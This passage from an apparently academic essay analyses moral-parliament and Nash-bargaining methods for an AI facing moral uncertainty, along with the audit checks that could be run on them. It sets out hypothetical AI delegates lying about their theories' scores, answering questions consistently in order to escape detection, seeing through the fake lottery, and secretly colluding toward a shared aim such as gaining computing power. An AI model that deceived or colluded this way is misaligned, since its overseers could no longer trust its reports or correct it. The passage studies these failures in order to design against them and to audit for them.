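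Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory must offer a way to approximate the large problem with small ones. The Nash solution does if each theory's scores add up across decisions. A central session could work out the overall bargain and send every copy a weight for each theory, equal to the theory's credence divided by its total gain over the disagreement point. Each copy would choose the option with the highest weighted sum of the theories' scores. No copy could then improve the overall bargain by choosing differently.

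In Jenny's case, each theory has 50% credence. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, both theories gain 19 points, so their weights are equal. The first copy compares 1 point for killing with 19 against it and lets the two die. The second compares 19 points for reducing extinction risk with 1 against it and funds that work. In effect, the copies maximise expected choiceworthiness on a scale that comes from the bargain.

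The central session still cannot calculate the weights without estimating what all the copies will face. The weights also go out of date. If one copy discovers something that doubles a theory's total gain, that theory's weight should fall by half everywhere, but copies that have not learned of the discovery will keep using the old weight.

Weights also don't determine the choice when the bargain is a lottery, because the options in the lottery then tie. Suppose 1,000 copies must each choose between two theories' favourite projects, and the bargain gives the first project a 60% chance. If each copy draws independently, about 600 will choose the first project. If identical copies generate their random numbers from the same starting value, all 1,000 will choose the same project. If each copy instead used an internal majority vote, all 1,000 would choose the first project.

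### A formula or a chamber of agents

A parliament that is only a formula has no delegates who could lie or discover that Bostrom's lottery is imaginary. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would realize this, at least over time.

Capable delegates might soon work out that the lottery is fake. Suppose one side has 55% of the seats, and a delegate is initially 99% sure that the lottery is real. If the larger side then wins ten votes in a row, she should be about 80% sure that it isn't, because a real lottery would produce that result only once in about 400 tries. Erasing her memory between sessions would hide the record from her. But philosophers have published the trick, and a delegate built from a language model may have read about it in training. Once the larger side knows that the option with the most votes always wins, it has no reason to make concessions.

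Delegates could also misstate their theories. For example, two equally likely theories might score three options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with a disagreement point of (0, 0). If both delegates are honest, the Nash solution is the second option, a compromise worth 0.7 to each theory. If Theory 1's delegate says that the compromise is worth only 0.4 to her theory, the solution becomes a lottery with an 83% chance of the compromise and a 17% chance of her theory's favourite option. By the theories' true scores, that lottery is worth 0.75 to Theory 1 and 0.58 to Theory 2.

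Computer scientists have asked whether computational complexity could deter voters from manipulating elections. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) describes a voting rule that makes it easy to find the winner but NP-complete for a voter to work out how to exploit what she knows about the other voters. It also shows that voters can manipulate many standard rules with little computation. This protection seems weak against superintelligent delegates, because NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases, and if an AI had shortcuts good enough to apply Kemeny's rule, its delegates would probably have shortcuts good enough to manipulate the vote.

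Delegates who are meant to oppose one another might also secretly cooperate. If one model plays every delegate, the delegates might share an aim that belongs to none of their theories, such as getting more computing power, and agree to support whatever advances it.

Agents are still useful because nobody knows how to write down a virtue ethicist's scores for thousands of unfamiliar plans, and an agent can interpret a theory or propose an option that no one had listed. Designers could let agents supply the scores and have a formula make the decision. This would prevent secret deals over votes, but the delegate who reported 0.4 instead of 0.7 would still gain by misreporting.

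### What an auditor could check

An auditor can rerun a formula with the same credences, options and scores. Sometimes she can check the answer with much less work than the AI needed to find it. For a Nash solution with lotteries, she divides each option's gain on each theory by that theory's gain from the proposed agreement, multiplies each result by the credence in that theory, and adds up the products for each option. If no option's total is above 1, no better agreement exists.

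If the theories in the last example have credences of 90% and 10%, the correct solution is a one in three chance of the compromise and a two in three chance of Theory 1's favourite. The table compares this with a faulty answer that gives a one in two chance of each.

| Option | Total for the correct agreement | Total for the faulty agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1's favourite | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Compromise | 1.00 | 0.94 |
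| Theory 2's favourite | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The 1.06 means that Theory 1's favourite should have had a better chance. If the AI can't use lotteries, the auditor can still calculate the highest product that lotteries would allow and treat it as a ceiling. In the five-issue example, the ceiling is 225, so she would know at once that a package with a product of 221 was close to the best.

She would have more trouble with Dodgson's rule. The AI could prove that C needs at most 11 swaps by showing her the swaps, but it would also have to convince her that no other option needs fewer. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that finding the winner is harder than any problem in NP, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. In large cases, there may therefore be no short proof that the right option won. Kemeny's rule has the same drawback.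 If outsiders will audit the parliament, this is a reason to prefer a simpler rule.

A single lottery draw can't show whether the odds were right. The auditor could require the AI to publish the odds before the draw and to use random numbers from a public source that the AI does not control.

None of these checks would show that the inputs were right. The auditor can compare the AI's past predictions with what happened, but she has no similar record to check its moral scores against. She also cannot tell from the list of options which ones are missing, though she can add her own and see whether the result changes.

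If the delegates are agents, someone checking the outcome can count the seats, recount the votes and read the recorded messages, but private messages between delegates might leave no trace in the official record. Rerunning the debate isn't a reliable check, because the same agents may say different things the second time. To look for collusion, the checker could replace one delegate with a separately trained model that represents the same theory and see whether the votes change.

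Questioning the delegate who reported 0.4 for the compromise might not expose her, because a careful liar would give answers consistent with that score. She would claim to prefer a 50% chance of her theory's favourite option to the compromise, even though her theory ranks the compromise higher. To catch her, the auditor would need an independent estimate of how much the theory values the compromise.
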